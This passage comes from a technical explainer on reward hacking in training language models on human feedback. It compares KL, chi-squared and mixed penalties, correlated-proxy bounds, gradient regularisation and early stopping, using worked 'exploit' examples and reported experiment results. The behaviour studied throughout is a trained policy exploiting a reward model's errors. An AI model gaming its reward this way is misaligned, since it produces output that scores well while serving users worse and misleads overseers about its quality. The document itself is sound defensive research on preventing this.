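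Independence matters too. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of true reward. But a proxy reward of 10 is far more likely to come from a true reward near 1 and an error near 9 than from a true reward of 10. Under stronger optimisation, the average true reward approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but high proxy scores favour the upper end of the interval.)

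To see which case applies in practice, they scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model with an open reward model. The scores were roughly normally distributed, while the distribution for random text was less clear. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores, but the highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

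Light-tailed scores suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. If the errors were also independent of the true reward, the gold reward should not have fallen in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It did fall, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors and the true reward are not independent, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on human feedback works.

### Chi-squared penalties

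The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1.

A policy that always gives the exploit has a KL divergence of 9.2 from the reference but a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of the reward model's error under a policy π is at most √(1 + χ²) times its root-mean-square error under the reference π₀. If the reward model is wrong by 9 on the exploit and correct elsewhere, its root-mean-square error under the reference is 0.09. For the policy that always gives the exploit, the bound is then 100 × 0.09 = 9, which equals the actual error.

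*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two divergences. If rewards span a range R, a KL penalty allows a response's probability to grow by a factor of up to about e^(R/β), while the mixed penalty allows only about 1 + R/β. At β = 0.5, the exploit's share falls from 99.98% with the KL penalty to 0.16% with the mixed penalty.

The mixed penalty is also stricter on good responses at the same β, so this comparison overstates its advantage. At β = 0.17, it lets the good response in the second problem reach 45%, the same share as under the KL penalty at β = 0.5, and the exploit's share is still only 0.5%. But the mixed penalty would hold back a good response just as much if it were as rare as the exploit.

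Huang and colleagues apply the mixed penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They prove that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a policy class that contains the penalised optimum, and the constant in its bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from the data.

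An experiment compared the mixed penalty with DPO on summaries written by a 1-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4o as the judge. At β = 0.05, the win rates after one epoch were 56.5% with the mixed penalty and 55.8% with DPO, a difference within the noise. After four epochs, they fell to 48.0% and 38.0%. At β = 0.005, the four-epoch win rates were 51.6% and 0.5%. The mixed penalty was much less sensitive to β, but too much training still reduced its win rate at β = 0.05.

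### Using the correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive the strength of a chi-squared penalty from the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Measure both gains in standard deviations under that policy, and let G be the gain in proxy reward. The gain in true reward is then at least

(1/ρ)(G − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)).

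Maximising this bound means subtracting λ√χ² from the proxy reward, with λ = σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation.

Suppose the proxy equals the true reward except that it adds 9 to the exploit, whose true reward is on average the same as the rest. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.996, so a proxy can correlate very highly with the true reward and still be exploitable. The formula gives λ = 0.09. For a policy that always exploits, √χ² is about 100, so the penalty is about 9, which cancels the exploit's extra score.

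Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings. In the language-model setting, they used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians over five runs at the best strength for each penalty, and the difference between the penalties is smaller than the variation among the KL runs.

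The choice of what to penalise made more difference in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin dosing, small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the distribution of doses gave no improvement over the reference policy, while penalising changes in the states and actions that the policy visited recovered most of the gain from training on the true reward. The two penalties are equivalent for a single chatbot reply, but not for an agent that takes many actions.

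Liu and colleagues instead train against the worst reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy. They find that the worst-case gain in true reward is exactly

ρG − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − G²).

For ρ = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1.5, this guarantees a gain of 0.38, compared with 0.33 from Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. But both expressions reach zero at χ² = G²/(1 − ρ²), so they guarantee an improvement for the same policies. Neither guarantees anything about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation does not constrain rewards there.

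### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid gaming without keeping the policy near its starting point. They subtract a penalty, γ‖∇J̃‖², from the expected proxy reward J̃, which favours parameters where the reward is flat. To estimate the penalty's gradient, they move the parameters slightly along the policy gradient, recompute the policy gradient there and take the difference. In their mathematics runs, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

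Their argument that flatness improves accuracy has three steps:

1. Penalising the gradient steers training towards flat maxima, where small parameter changes barely reduce the proxy reward.
2. At a flat maximum, similar responses from the policy rarely have very different proxy rewards.
3. If similar responses have similar *true* rewards, a large difference in proxy reward between them must be an error.

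The third step gives a lower bound on the reward model's error. Suppose a fraction P of response pairs have true rewards at most k apart but proxy rewards more than K apart. The Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds its best value by at least 2(σ(K) − σ(k))²P, where σ is the logistic function. For K = 3, k = 0.5 and P = 10%, this bound is 0.022.

The argument applies to policies that choose a continuous action with Gaussian noise, which language models don't do. It also needs a measure of similarity under which similar outputs have similar true rewards. This is doubtful in mathematics, where changing one digit can make an answer wrong. Most importantly, the argument shows that sharp maxima imply errors, but it doesn't show that flat ones are accurate. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a flat but wrong maximum.

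The exploit example shows this limit. A policy that always exploits has the highest proxy reward and a gradient of zero, so it remains the best solution under the penalty. The penalty can still prevent training from reaching that policy, because the gradient must grow before it shrinks to zero. With a single alternative response and γ = 1, exact gradient ascent stops when the policy chooses the exploit 3% of the time, and it would stop at the same point if the response deserved its score.

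In the experiments, the gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty on every task in the table. The first three rows show win rates on an instruction-following dataset, judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The other rows show accuracy on school mathematics problems, with training rewards from a language-model judge or from fixed rules.

| Task | Parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
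| Instructions | 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions | 1.5 billion | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions | 3 billion | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, model as judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, fixed rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

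Gaming was worst for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a language-model judge and no KL penalty. Its accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. There was less to exploit with fixed rules instead of a judge, and the KL penalty mostly slowed learning.

Some of the gradient penalty's advantage may come from the training settings. In the mathematics runs, Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty, and they used a larger step size with the gradient penalty (5 × 10⁻⁶ against 3 × 10⁻⁶). Many of the results come from single runs.

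They also tested *reference resets*, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference with the current policy every few hundred steps. On summaries, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but made almost no difference for the strongest model (82.0% against 82.5%).

In theory, resets only weaken the penalty. If training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds multiply the reference probabilities by e^(r̂/β) k times, which is the same as one round with β/k. In the experiment, runs with and without resets had similar proxy rewards where the formula predicts a match, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to flatter solutions, since the gradient norm, the sharpness and the reward model's loss all fell towards the end of each round. Alternatively, the rounds may have ended before reaching their optima,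 in which case the equivalence does not hold.

### Smaller steps and early stopping

Small steps and early stopping also act as penalties, and in one idealised case they are exactly equivalent to a KL penalty. Suppose each update multiplies the probability of every response by e^(η r̂(a)) and then renormalises. This is the natural policy gradient for a table of logits. After updates whose step sizes add up to S, the policy is proportional to π₀(a) e^(S r̂(a)), which is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/S. The exploit therefore makes up 0.9%, 45% or 99.98% of responses if training stops at S = 0.5, 1 or 2.

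The schedule matters here only through the sum of its step sizes. Linear decay to zero halves this sum compared with a constant step size of the same peak and length, so it has the same effect as doubling β. It can't reduce the exploit's share without also reducing the gain from good responses. With sampled gradients, decay also reduces noise, but it doesn't reduce a consistent error in the reward.

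The ordinary policy gradient makes early stopping harder, because a rare exploit takes over late and suddenly. With a single alternative response, the exploit reaches 0.9% only when S is about 550, then reaches 45% after S grows by another 7.

Experiments confirm that the timing of stopping matters. In one of Huang and colleagues' two-epoch runs, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then declined. For the instruction-following runs, Ackermann and colleagues chose the stopping point by win rate, using the same GPT-4.1 Nano judge that had labelled the comparisons. They used this win rate as a stand-in for the true reward and did not rely on the proxy reward or signs of instability. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they stopped after 9 to 22 minutes with the gradient penalty and after 20 to 41 minutes with the KL penalty.

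They also tried reducing the penalty β to β/i in round i while keeping the original reference. This gave higher gold rewards than a constant β but lower ones than resetting the reference. The best step size was larger with the gradient penalty than with the other methods. These tests changed β, the step size or the stopping time, so they do not show whether a linear or cosine schedule would reduce gaming.

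### What each remedy needs to know

A method needs some information about the true reward to prevent reward gaming reliably. Two worlds can have the same reference policy and proxy rewards, even though the rare response is 9 better than the rest in one and 9 worse in the other. A method that uses only the reference policy and the proxy must give that response the same probability q in both worlds. Compared with the best policy, it loses 9(1 − q) of expected true reward in the first world and 9q in the second, so it loses at least 4.5 in one of them.

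| Remedy | Information about the true reward |
|---|---|
| KL penalty | Measurements at several values of β, or a limit on how much the proxy overrates rare responses |
| Chi-squared penalty or worst-case training | The correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy |
| Penalty on suspicious samples | Other reward models that make different errors |
| Gradient penalty | Assurance that similar responses have similar true rewards, and measurements to choose γ |
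| Smaller steps or early stopping | Repeated measurements during training |

Wang and colleagues use such measurements directly. Their method draws several candidate responses from the reference model and chooses among them using a weighted sum of scores from that model and others. It sets the weights by gradient ascent on the true reward for a small calibration set. A weight may become negative, which reverses the influence of a badly misaligned reward model.

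However, a small sample can miss rare exploits. A sample of 1,000 responses from the reference policy has only a 10% chance of including an exploit with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the sample misses the exploit, the measured correlation in the earlier example would be 1 instead of 0.996, and the recommended chi-squared penalty would be zero.
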